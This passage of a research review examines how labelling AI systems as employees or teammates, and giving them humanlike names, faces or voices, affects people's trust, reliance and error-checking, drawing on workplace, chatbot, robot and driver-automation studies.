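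The introductions also differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the tool group were told they had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Six months of service is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, whatever the system is called. The tool's user had also produced the drafts personally, while ALEX-3 had produced them for its manager. Comparing the tool group with the human employee group helps separate these differences from the AI label, because Alex had also been there for six months and done the drafting. In firms with AI agents on the organization chart, managers who thought Alex had written the documents scored about 0.05 higher on F1 than the tool group and asked for review 14 points less often. Delegation and length of service therefore don't seem to be enough to make managers careless, although six months without trouble might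 reassure people more about software than about a recent hire.

Wiles and colleagues present a further comparison with the human employee as a separate check, but it is the same regression with a different baseline group. It therefore gives the same difference of 0.084 in F1 and adds no further evidence.

The results have not changed much as the paper has circulated. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) advertised the same figures in April. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a human resources trade article, describes a July version that has a new subtitle, "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", but still reports a 16% fall confined to the same subgroup. Repeating the experiment with only managers from firms that have AI agents on the organizational chart would do more to settle the matter than another revision of the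 paper.

### Missing more errors while asking for more help

If the subgroup result is real, too much trust in ALEX-3 seems a poor explanation for it. A manager who leaves an error in a draft has accepted wrong output, which is consistent with overreliance. But these managers also asked for a second opinion more often, and people who trust a machine too much shouldn't want one. Greater trust should also have made them more confident about signing off the documents, but the label had no detectable effect on their confidence.

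Wiles thinks the label makes people see checking as someone else's job. She told HRD that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet see the mistake as their own, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made it. On this account, the managers were "kicking it down the road", as she put it, because they no longer saw the drafts as theirs to correct, not because they were especially impressed by ALEX-3.

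Alternatively, the managers may have asked for help because they knew they had reviewed the drafts badly. Wiles and colleagues count a decision as well aligned if a manager requested review after performing badly or declined it after performing well. In firms with AI agents on the chart, the AI employee label raised the share of well-aligned decisions from roughly 51% to 68%, which looks like better judgement.

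However, much of that rise could have come simply from managers asking for review more often. If four in five managers caught fewer than half of the errors (an invented but plausible figure), then asking for review was the right choice for four in five. Managers who asked at random half the time would be right 50% of the time, while managers who asked at random 72% of the time would be right 63% of the time, with no more insight into their own work. A second version of the measure compares the requests with how well managers thought they had done, and there the label brought no detectable improvement. The extra requests were often justified, but they don't seem to have come from managers noticing that they had done badly.

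Whether the company ends up with worse documents depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment didn't include. A rough calculation is possible. With the tool label, managers in these firms caught 37% of the errors and half of them asked for another review. With the AI employee label, they caught about 30% and 72% asked. If the second reviewer finds a share *r* of whatever errors remain, the total share caught is:

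- AI tool: 0.37 + (0.63 × 0.50 × *r*)
- AI employee: 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.72 × *r*)

The two are equal when *r* is about 0.37, which is also the rate at which managers with the tool label caught errors. A second reviewer who caught errors at that rate would leave the company with about as many errors as before and add 22 reviews for every 100 managers. A better reviewer would leave fewer errors, while a worse one, or one who assumed that the manager had already checked the draft properly, would leave more. The errors that survive a first review are probably also harder to find. The calculation assumes that managers who asked for review had missed no more errors than those who didn't.

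This suggests that if the airport's evening screeners think of the program as a colleague with its own responsibilities, they may check its results less closely and call the supervisor more often, even without believing everything it reports. Counting how often they overrule the program could miss this, and counting how often they ask for help might even make them look more careful.

### Where the responsibility goes

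In Wiles's explanation, the label affects checking by shifting accountability. Managers with AI agents on the chart gave themselves 51 of the 100 points when the drafts came from a tool, and about 42 when they came from ALEX-3. Nearly all of the difference went to the AI. Wiles and colleagues call this an "accountability wedge", because the managers moved responsibility to a system that no one can discipline, dismiss or sue. Krass cites one of their interviews, with a manager whose organization has an AI agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made the mistake.

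The managers' answers had no consequences for them. They also gave those answers after the review, so the experiment can't show that feeling less accountable caused anyone to miss an error. A manager who had done a poor job might equally have been glad to share the blame.

The shift in accountability may not depend on having AI agents on the organizational chart either. When Wiles and colleagues split the sample by company size instead, the AI employee label raised the accountability assigned to the AI by between 5 and 6 points in firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, and lowered the manager's by about as much. That result is statistically stronger than the one for firms with AI agents on the chart, yet F1 in the smaller firms did not fall. If the result is not due to chance, people can hold a machine partly responsible for a document and still check the document as well as before.

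Other experiments have found that the way an AI is described changes whom people hold responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), a humanlike description of an art-making AI led people to hold the artist less responsible and the technologist more responsible. The artist, who uses the system and puts a name to the result, is in roughly the same position as Wiles's managers and loses responsibility in the same way. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), language that presented AIs as agents led people to hold the companies behind them less responsible for mistakes, even among people with more experience of AI. The two studies found opposite effects on the makers' responsibility, perhaps because one concerned making art and the other concerned mistakes.

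Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies name a human owner for every AI agent and set minimum standards for review, so that requests for another reviewer add to a manager's own checking instead of replacing it. They did not test either measure.

### Other changes of description

It is hard to find experiments that give people wrong output under both a tool label and a teammate label, then count the errors they miss. The experiment with the fictitious model Theta came close, but its videos described language models in general instead of labelling Theta. Several other experiments changed something else about how an AI was presented and recorded what people did.

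In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts, such as a description of a favourite food, while a language model suggested how to continue each sentence. Some first saw bar charts of the AI's "values", which the researchers had obtained by asking the model 15 questions from an international values survey. One chart showed how important family, friends, work and religion were in the AI's "life". The researchers measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI.

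Reliance was 20% lower on average in the three groups that saw charts of the AI's feelings about family, which suggests that a humanlike description doesn't always draw people towards a machine. But only one of these groups differed significantly from the group without charts, with 24% of its text coming from the AI instead of 36%. That group answered questions about its own values after writing, whereas the group without charts answered them before. The two groups that answered first and then saw the charts are a cleaner comparison, and neither relied on the AI significantly less. The analysis also appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

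Even if the effect is real, it concerns a different kind of reliance. A suggested sentence about someone's favourite food may be bland or untrue to their life, but it isn't wrong in the way a budget total can be. People who replaced it with their own words were making the text more personal, so their edits are weak evidence of whether they would have caught an error.

Zhang, Chong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University went further than changing the AI's label. In *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate* (2023), they paired people with an AI that performed either well or badly, and led some of them to believe it was another human. People accepted its decisions less often when they thought it was human. The pair's performance depended on how good the AI was, and who people thought they were working with had no significant effect. Carnegie Mellon University's *Trust in an AI Versus a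 Human Teammate* describes the same pattern in two tasks, chess puzzles and the design of trusses (the frameworks that hold up roofs and bridges).

In this work, people rated the badly performing partner as more competent and more helpful when they believed it was human, but disguising the machine as a human made them less willing overall to accept its decisions. An employer who read only the ratings would wrongly conclude that a more human presentation increases reliance. If calling an AI a teammate makes it seem a little more like a human colleague, these results suggest that people might follow it slightly less. But the word "teammate" doesn't hide that the partner is a machine, whereas the disguise did.

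Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, and attributed it either to an AI or to a radiologist. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate whichever source they believed it came from, according to the summary in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*. In a similar experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice more highly when they thought it came from an AI, and they were most accurate when that advice came with marks on the X-ray. All of the advice in that experiment was correct, so it didn't test whether physicians would catch mistakes.

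## Do humanlike names, faces and voices raise trust and reliance?

Employers who call a machine a colleague often give it a name too, as with ALEX-3, and designers of robots and chatbots add faces, voices and a friendly manner. Researchers have tested these humanlike cues far more often than the word "teammate". The cues are also harder to ignore. A screener may forget within an hour that the supervisor called the baggage program a member of the team, but a warm voice is noticeable every time the program speaks. If cues this strong have little effect on trust, the label alone probably has little effect too.

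### A self-driving car called Iris

In the best-known experiment, Waytz, Heafner and Epley randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to one of three cars (*The Mind in the Machine*, 2014). One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features, suggested when to use them and described what was about to happen. The last group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris and presented it as female, and a recorded human voice delivered the experimenter's script.

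After a six-minute drive, participants answered eight questions about trust, such as how confident they were that the car would drive the next course safely. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit everyone except one person, who was driving the ordinary car and avoided it. Waytz and colleagues filmed participants and recorded their heart rates, and 42 students rated how startled each person looked in the films. The researchers reasoned that people who trust their car stay calmer in a crash, so they combined the heart-rate changes and startle ratings into a measure of behavioural trust, with smaller reactions counting as more trust.

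The table compares Iris with the unnamed self-driving car. It gives the differences in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Iris compared with the unnamed car |
|---|---|
| Humanlike mental abilities | +0.65 |
| Liking | no significant difference |
| Trust, from the questionnaire | about +0.3, not significant |
| Trust, from heart rate and startle | +0.68 |
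| Trust, both combined | +0.48 |
| Blame and punishment of the car and its makers | −0.44 |

The gain in trust came mainly from how calm people were and much less from the trust they reported, though the paper's discussion states that people reported trusting Iris more. Calmness in a crash is a doubtful sign of trust, because a pleasant voice might relax someone who has no opinion of the car's driving. The measure also failed a simple check, because heart rate and startle did not differ significantly between people with the unnamed self-driving car and people in the ordinary car, even though the first group reported far more trust in their car, by 0.98 standard deviations.

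Staying calm is also different from relying on the car. Waytz and colleagues recorded one behaviour closer to reliance, the share of time people spent looking away from the simulator. It was under 3% in both self-driving cars, so there is no sign that Iris made anyone less watchful, although a six-minute drive in a laboratory gives people little chance to become careless.

Waytz and colleagues attribute their result to mind perception. They argue that Iris seemed to have a mind, and that people trust a thoughtful driver more than a thoughtless one. But they measured mind perception by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These questions are close to asking how well the car drives, so the correlation between the answers and trust isn't surprising. Iris also announced what was about to happen, whereas a person did so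 in the other self-driving car. Participants heard much the same information, but a car seems to know more when it makes the announcements itself. The experiment also can't show whether the name, gender or voice mattered, because Iris had all three.

### Humanlike robots and humanlike descriptions

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, pooled 187 effects from 78 studies. Humanlike features improved people's responses to robots by 0.50 standard deviations on average, and their trust by 0.73. The trust difference means that a typical person who meets the humanlike robot trusts it more than about 77% of people who meet the plainer one do. But people did not reliably perform their tasks better. The features may have made people accept more of what a robot does without making them better at spotting its mistakes,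 or they may have raised trust ratings without changing behaviour at all.

The most relevant result for labels comes from studies in which the robot looked and acted the same for everyone, and only some people heard it described as humanlike. The average effect of the description was 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.41. That is practically nothing, since the typical person who heard the humanlike description would score higher than about 52% of the people who didn't. On this evidence, most of the effect of humanlike design comes from what people see and hear, and very little from what they are told about the robot.

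However, the interval is wide because few studies tested descriptions alone. Its upper end is not far below the average for humanlike features in general, so the analysis has not ruled out a moderate benefit from description, or a moderate harm. The analysis also concerns robots, and someone standing next to a robot can judge it by its arm, its speed and what it drops, as well as by a sentence of introduction. Chatbot users have little to go on except words, so an introduction might matter more to them. It might also matter less, because the chatbot's fluent replies already seem human. Finally, these descriptions made the robot sound human, which is not the same as presenting it as a teammate.

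*How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots* (Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel, 2022) concludes that wording is an effective way to raise workers' initial trust in robots that share their workspace, but that the effect of humanlike wording depended on a cooperative relation between worker and robot. A related thesis, *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing*, adds that workers' fear of being replaced by technology also affects trust, and that wording can influence this fear.

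If Kopp and colleagues are right that the humanlike part of team language works only with the cooperative part, an average over experiments that vary only how human a robot sounds could miss an effect of team language. This would also fit the 1996 desert survival experiment, in which a shared evaluation influenced people but a team name did not. But initial trust is what people feel before they have worked with the machine. A few shifts of seeing whether the robot jams would probably affect their trust more than any introduction.

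### Newer meta-analyses that include AI systems

The evidence is less limited to robots than it was in 2021. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features and trust. The correlation was stronger for agents without a physical body than for robots. *Talking body*, a 2024 paper about the bodies and voices of social agents, describes another meta-analysis that also found a positive effect on trust, using 108 samples with about 11,000 people and covering service robots, chatbots and other AI.

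Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis found a stronger link between humanlike features and trust when the machine was a kind of servant than when it was a collaborator, which is harder to reconcile with the factory research. The findings may not contradict each other, because Kopp and colleagues compared descriptions of the same sort of robot, whereas the meta-analysis compared whole studies. Studies of servants and collaborators probably differ in their tasks, their participants and how serious a mistake would be. Still, the meta-analysis doesn't support the idea that humanlike cues work best on something people already regard as a partner. The workplace results are also mixed: humanlike appearance and personality had a stronger link with trust outside organisations, while a humanlike voice had a stronger link inside them.

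Reviewers who focus on recent experiments are more sceptical. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review from September 2026, concludes that experiments since the arrival of generative AI show no clear causal effect of humanlike cues on trust, though it does not rule out an effect that develops over months of use. Reviewers may disagree because humanlike cues can correlate positively with trust without causing it.

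### Cues that people don't respond to

For a humanlike cue to raise reliance in the way Waytz and colleagues propose, people must see the machine as more human, trust it more as a result, and then act on that trust. The first step often fails. *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness* (Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, 2023) found that simple cues did not make people see an automated agent as more human or trust it more. This result doesn't contradict the idea that seeming human raises trust, because the agent never seemed more human. But it suggests that small cosmetic changes, of which a label is among the smallest, may do little to change trust.

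Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, measured the effect of each cue separately. They had 1,256 people ask a chatbot for investment advice. They tested all eight combinations of image (a photo of a person or a picture of a computer), name (David or a code such as "bot#156") and conversational style (warm and chatty or procedural). Participants then rated on seven-point scales how humanlike the chatbot was and how much they trusted its competence (cognitive trust) and its warmth and goodwill (affective trust).

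The chatty style raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.29 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. The photo added 0.20 points, which was borderline significant, and the name added a negligible 0.007. A chatbot with a human face and the name David, but a machinelike way of writing, scored no higher than one with a computer picture, a code instead of a name and the same machinelike writing. A human face may raise expectations that machinelike writing fails to meet. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on machines that people find unsettling because they are almost human, similarly warns that very humanlike agents can cause discomfort and lead people to expect humanlike behaviour.

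None of the three cues had a significant effect on either kind of trust. Yet people who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues take this to mean that the cues work indirectly, by changing how human the chatbot seems. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. If both correlations were entirely causal, the chatty style would raise affective trust by 0.18 × 0.59, or about 0.11 standard deviations, and cognitive trust by about 0.07. With some 630 people on each side of the comparison, the margin of error is about 0.11, so the experiment would miss effects of that size about half the time or more. The cues may have a tiny effect on trust or none at all, and the strong correlation is little help in predicting how much a designer could raise trust by adding them.

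Reani and colleagues also report that seeing the chatbot as human lowers the perceived risk of its advice through trust. This holds for the path through cognitive trust, but overall, people who saw the chatbot as more human tended to rate the investment as slightly riskier (a correlation of 0.10). The experiment did not measure reliance, since no one invested any money.

### The same chatbot in six countries

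Most of this research comes from a few rich countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 3,500 people spent about four minutes chatting in their own language with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, on everyday topics such as food. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

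In the first study, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 68% rated the chatbot as humanlike and 75% as conscious. But when asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, people mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it answered (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Rating scales may therefore prompt judgments that people would not otherwise make, which is a reason for caution about studies that correlate ratings of a machine's mind with trust.

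The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied two sets of cues, design and sociability. The humanlike design had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji, an informal tone and uneven response times, while the other design had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral answers. The more sociable version showed warmth and empathy and asked follow-up questions, while the less sociable version had a factual manner.

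To measure trust through behaviour, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a trust game with real incentives. In games of this kind, a player decides how much to hand over to a partner, the amount grows, and the partner decides how much to give back. Participants could entrust the chatbot with up to 100 points. Compared with the least humanlike version, the most humanlike one had these effects:

- People rated it as more humanlike, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale.
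- They did not rate it as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.
- They took a more active part in the conversation, by 0.25 standard deviations.
- They entrusted it with almost exactly the same number of points (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations).

The last result makes even a small average effect on this measure unlikely. It comes from about 600 people per version, and the interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.12. Reported trust did not rise significantly either.

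Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think that trust stayed the same because the chatbot didn't seem any more able or any closer to sharing people's goals. This would explain part of the difference from Iris, whose voice and name did raise ratings of how smart and perceptive the car was. It also fits with what Colombatto and colleagues found, that people took more advice from ChatGPT if they thought it intelligent. A humanlike cue may raise trust only to the extent that it makes a machine look more competent. This is a reasonable guess, not an established result, because it relies on comparing different experiments.

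The trust game is a limited test of reliance because it measures whether people expect the chatbot to share, which is closer to a judgement of its goodwill than of its accuracy. Someone may give a chatbot 80 points and still check every figure it produces. A four-minute chat about cooking also gives people no reason to depend on the chatbot. The researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots and so has an interest in the conclusion that humanlike design is not risky in itself. However, they registered their exclusion criteria in advance and published the conversations.

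Results differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike cues raised reported trust, willingness to use the AI again and the sense that it was a friend. In Japan, people who got the humanlike design without the extra warmth reported less trust and less interest in using it again. These are exploratory comparisons with about 100 people per version in each country. Six countries, six outcomes and three humanlike versions make 108 comparisons, and about five would be significant by chance even if the cues had no effect. According to the paper's summary, the cues made the chatbot seem more human in every country, but for the most humanlike version the increase was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The negative results in Japan may therefore have occurred because the cues were unconvincing.

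Researchers had often expected the opposite in Japan, since some Japanese traditions attribute a spirit to objects. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of research on chatbot adoption, finds that seeing a chatbot as humanlike is more strongly associated with trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and less strongly where individualism is higher. Both findings could be true if people in Japan trust a chatbot that strikes them as human but are put off by one that is obviously trying to seem human. If a company uses the same assistant in several countries, results from American participants may not hold elsewhere, and there is too little data to predict where they will.

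### A voice, the word "I" and four generations

Pronouns are the cue closest to a label, because changing them alters only a word or two. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested pronouns together with voice on 2,165 Americans. Participants clicked to send 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. Its answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and appeared as text, either alone or read aloud by a synthetic female voice. The voice added no information to the text, unlike a voice that indicates how unsure the machine is.

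*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations in a new analysis of 1,485 of these people. The use of "I" made no difference to anything the study measured. The voice made the system seem slightly more human, by about half a point on a scale that goes up to 25, and made people rate its answers as slightly more accurate. It did not detectably change how trustworthy people found the system overall. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have stopped reading the opening phrase, which appeared 20 times, so a more varied use of "I" might have more effect.

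After each answer, participants also said whether they would check it against another source. The voice had no direct effect on this when the analysis controlled for how accurate and how risky they thought the answer was. However, the voice affected perceived accuracy, and people were less inclined to check answers they thought accurate. A voice could therefore reduce checking a little by making answers sound right, which would not show up as a direct effect. The experiment did not record whether anyone actually checked an answer. All of the answers were accurate, so it also could not test reliance on wrong ones.

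Age made more difference than the humanlike cues did. People aged 18 to 26 saw the system as less human than the other generations did, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. Because the answers were correct, this group was slightly too cautious, though the same caution might help them with a system that makes mistakes. Baby boomers, aged 58 to 77, saw the system as more human than average but rated its answers as less accurate than average, which counts against the view that people believe a system more when it seems human. Older people were more likely to say they would check answers about health and medication, and less likely to say they would check those about cooking and travel. Age did not change the effect of the voice, so these results give no evidence that humanlike cues sway older users more easily.

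### Following a humanlike robot that is guessing

Unlike most of these studies, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people followed bad advice. In the first experiment, 135 participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, introduced as a partner, gave its opinion, which was random, though participants didn't know this. The robot warned them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

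When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. If their initial accuracy was the same whether or not the robot later disagreed, they must have given up about 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their wrong ones. They could tell good advice from bad to some degree (d′ of about 0.5), but not nearly well enough to make up for how often they gave in. People who thought the robot was more intelligent were more strongly influenced by it.

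Whether the robot was a life-sized machine in the room or a projection on a screen made no difference to these decisions. Both versions had a humanlike face, voice and gestures, so we can't tell from the first experiment what those contributed. In a second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared virtual robots that were more or less humanlike, and people trusted the most humanlike one modestly more than the least humanlike one. This effect was small compared with people's general readiness to defer, since they reversed most of their decisions when any of the robots disagreed, including the least humanlike one. They did so on a hard task, when they were unsure of their own memory (average confidence was 55 out of 100) and no one told them whether they or the robot had been right.

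## Does team language hide a machine's limits from its operators?

Some researchers think that calling a machine something like a "partner", as Holbrook and colleagues did with their guessing robot, makes people more likely to follow it when it is wrong. They argue that calling a machine a teammate leads people to expect things it can't do, and that its operators may discover its limits too late.

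The argument has four steps:

1. Operators who hear the word "teammate" expect what a human teammate would offer. This includes shared goals, *common ground* (knowledge and assumptions that both sides hold in common), and backup when one of them slips.
2. The machine doesn't offer these things, or offers them only in some situations.
3. The operators don't notice.
4. They therefore monitor the machine less closely than its limits require.

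Suppose the airport's program finds guns and knives well, but its makers never trained it to find explosives. A human colleague who couldn't recognise explosives would probably say so and ask someone else to look, but the program would leave a bag containing them unflagged. A screener who thinks of the program as a teammate might assume that an unflagged bag has been fully checked.

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who wrote in 2007 that calling robots teammates implies they can fill a human role and encourages people to treat them as human teammates. He also cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that humanlike robots lead people to expect them to take responsibility,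 which robots can't do. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, accepts that the worry about unrealistic expectations has merit but still defends team language.

Groom and Nass, however, expected a different outcome from the one in step 4. They wrote, "When expectations go unmet, a negative response is unavoidable." On their account, people notice that the robot falls short and turn against it, which would produce underreliance.

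Team language can leave operators disappointed by failures they see, but the concern that it hides a machine's limits is mainly about failures they can't easily see. A robot that drops a part in front of its operator will disappoint, while a screener whose program passes a bag of explosives has no reason to be disappointed until much later, if ever.

### Team concepts as requirements for the machine

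Defenders of team language mostly use it to say what engineers should build. In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues listed ten challenges in making machines work as well as human teammates, such as making them predictable, controllable and able to negotiate about goals. Shneiderman cites this list to support his caution, while *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) cites it as a basis for building better teammates.

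Johnson and Vera compare teamwork to playing a duet. Two pianists need to know their own parts, but they also need to keep together, and that takes skills a soloist doesn't use. Johnson and Vera emphasise three properties that a machine needs for this:

- *Observability* means that others can see its relevant status and what it knows. The baggage program would show that it had checked a bag for metal and not for explosives.
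- *Predictability* means that others can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. A screener would know which kinds of bag it is likely to misjudge.
- *Directability* means that others can influence what it does. A screener could tell it to examine one corner of a bag again.

Johnson and Vera use the phrase "invisible incompetence" for machine limits that users have no way to see, and argue that these prevent people from calibrating their trust. Critics of team language make the same complaint, but Johnson and Vera's remedy is to make the machine a better teammate. One of their examples is airline pilots who didn't know the limits of their automation, a problem researchers were already describing in 1989. Cockpit automation is not usually presented as a colleague, so a machine's limits can stay hidden without team language.

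Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, list five requirements for a team of people and machines. The machine must have a high level of agency, meaning the capability and authority to act. It must communicate, and it must convey what it intends to do. The people and the machine must share an understanding of the task and of each other's strengths and weaknesses, and they must depend on each other's work. An ordinary autopilot does not meet these requirements. A pilot sets its heading and altitude, much as a passenger chooses a floor in a lift, and can easily verify what it does. With an autonomous aircraft flying alongside, by contrast, the pilot has to give up some control and believe that it will help when needed.

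This distinction suggests a reply that Lyons and colleagues don't make outright, which is that the word "tool" can hide a machine's autonomy. People generally expect a tool to do nothing until they use it. HR Reporter's *AI as 'teammate'?* describes marketing programs that collect people's LinkedIn profiles, write emails to them, and send the emails without anyone reading them first. An employee who hears that such a program is an email tool might reasonably expect it to wait for approval, and so underestimate its autonomy and perhaps supervise it too little. Mohammad Keyhani, the business professor who gives the example, still opposes the word "teammate" because he thinks it implies that nobody else is responsible for the output.

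The National Academies' committee argues more broadly that an AI system could be a team member, unlike the gun, helmet and map a soldier may depend on. Those have no roles of their own and no shared understanding with the soldier, while an AI system could have both. The committee also expects people and machines to need more coordination as machines become more capable, and thinks research on human teams can help designers meet that need. For people and machines to work well together, it says, people must be able to understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time.

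The committee answers the objection that machines aren't people by pointing out that armies have long worked with dogs, birds and sea mammals. Some writers on combat aircraft go further and would treat operators as handlers. In *Tools or Teammates?*, an online discussion among human factors researchers, Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University suggests considering machine teammates "as members of another species" (quoted in McCarthy, 2023). A dog handler can value the dog's ability to smell explosives while knowing that it can't read a label.

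This reply depends on operators understanding "teammate" as the committee defines it, and they may not. In the committee's view, the word doesn't imply that a machine is humanlike or as able as a person, and using it doesn't take control away from people. A screener who hears the word from a supervisor has probably not read that definition. The National Academies report itself observes that people attribute human qualities to all types of machines, including robot vacuum cleaners.

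### Words, design or fact?

The two sides largely agree that machines are still limited as teammates. The National Academies' committee says that current AI systems fall "substantially short" of being effective teammates. Johnson and Vera think that dogs are much better teammates than the most sophisticated technology in use, and that a two-year-old has amazing teaming abilities by comparison.

The committee describes an experiment in which a computer program took one of three roles in a simulated drone crew and exchanged messages with its two human teammates in restricted English. The program communicated successfully but didn't anticipate what its teammates would need to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. They also picked up the program's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. Lyons and colleagues report that in related work, crews with the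 program performed as well as crews of human novices, but worse than a crew that included an expert. A supervisor who looked only at the overall score might have missed the program's poor teamwork.

These judgements date from 2019 to 2022, before fluent chatbots came into wide use. The committee listed natural language as a remaining obstacle, and it is much less of one now. But the program in the drone crew failed to volunteer information, which is a separate skill from conversation. If a machine converses fluently but doesn't mention what its teammates need to know, its limits may be harder to notice than those of a machine that speaks in restricted English, because people expect a competent colleague to converse fluently.

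The dispute over wording is also narrower than it seems. Shneiderman objects to designers taking the teammate metaphor as their guide, but says that users "should feel fine about describing their computers as teammates". The committee defends the metaphor "for research and design", but considers it misleading to encourage anthropomorphism by giving AI systems humanlike features. Others object to the wording itself. In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni calls it a mistake to say "partner", because the word anthropomorphizes AI.

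Shneiderman describes a team that built a rescue robot to send its operators text messages about what it was "seeing", though a photo or video would have shown them more, and faster. Here the team metaphor hid things from the operators through the display, rather than through anything they believed about the robot. Johnson and Vera would presumably dislike this design too, because it makes the robot's situation harder to observe. The larger design disagreement is over how much authority the machine should have. Shneiderman wants "tele-bots", devices under human control like the da Vinci surgical robot, which moves instruments as a surgeon guides them. Lyons and colleagues want machines that can decide and act on their own, at least where conditions change too fast for detailed instructions. The National Academies' committee also wants some autonomy, but with a human in charge of the team.

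The remaining question is whether operators who hear the word "teammate" misjudge what the machine can do. This is a question of fact, so definitions and comparisons with dogs can't settle it. The debate continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a collection of essays on the subject. *What’s in a Name?*, a 2026 paper on AI roles and mind perception, says that adoption of the term has outpaced evidence about it.

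### Names that change what drivers believe

Some evidence that a name can change beliefs about a machine's limits comes from cars. Several manufacturers sell Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed at the same time but still requires the driver's full attention.

In 2018 Eric Teoh surveyed 2,005 US drivers by telephone for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). His paper is also called *What's in a Name?*. He gave each driver two of five system names, chosen at random, and asked whether various activities would be safe while each system was on. He didn't tell them the brands or what the systems did. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot". At most 33% thought so for any of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant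 Plus and ProPilot Assist). Six percent thought it would be fine to take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 points is far too large to be due to chance. If the name caused the gap, about one driver in seven would wrongly believe that hands-free driving is safe because the system is called Autopilot.

The answers also put the systems in the wrong order. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, using a camera to check that they were watching the road, while Tesla's Autopilot required hands on the wheel. Yet people going by the names alone were most relaxed about taking their hands off the wheel with Autopilot.

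Teoh randomised the names, but many drivers had probably seen Autopilot in the news or knew that it belonged to Tesla. Their answers may therefore reflect what they had heard about the cars as well as what the word means. The survey also measured beliefs about systems that most of the drivers had never used.

An experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoids the problem of reputation by using invented names. As AAA Foundation's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system* explains, the researchers recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and trained them all on the same one. Half learned about "AutonoDrive", with training that emphasised convenience and what the system could do. The other half learned about "DriveAssist", with training that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Neither version left out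 important safety information. The Roanoke Star's *New research indicates marketing of driver assist technologies may be misleading* (2020) reports how many people in each group held these beliefs:

| Belief about the system | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| It can act to avoid a vehicle that steers into the car from the side | 42% | 4% |
| It can slow down by itself on a tight curve | 56% | 27% |
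| It would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |
| It would make them more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |

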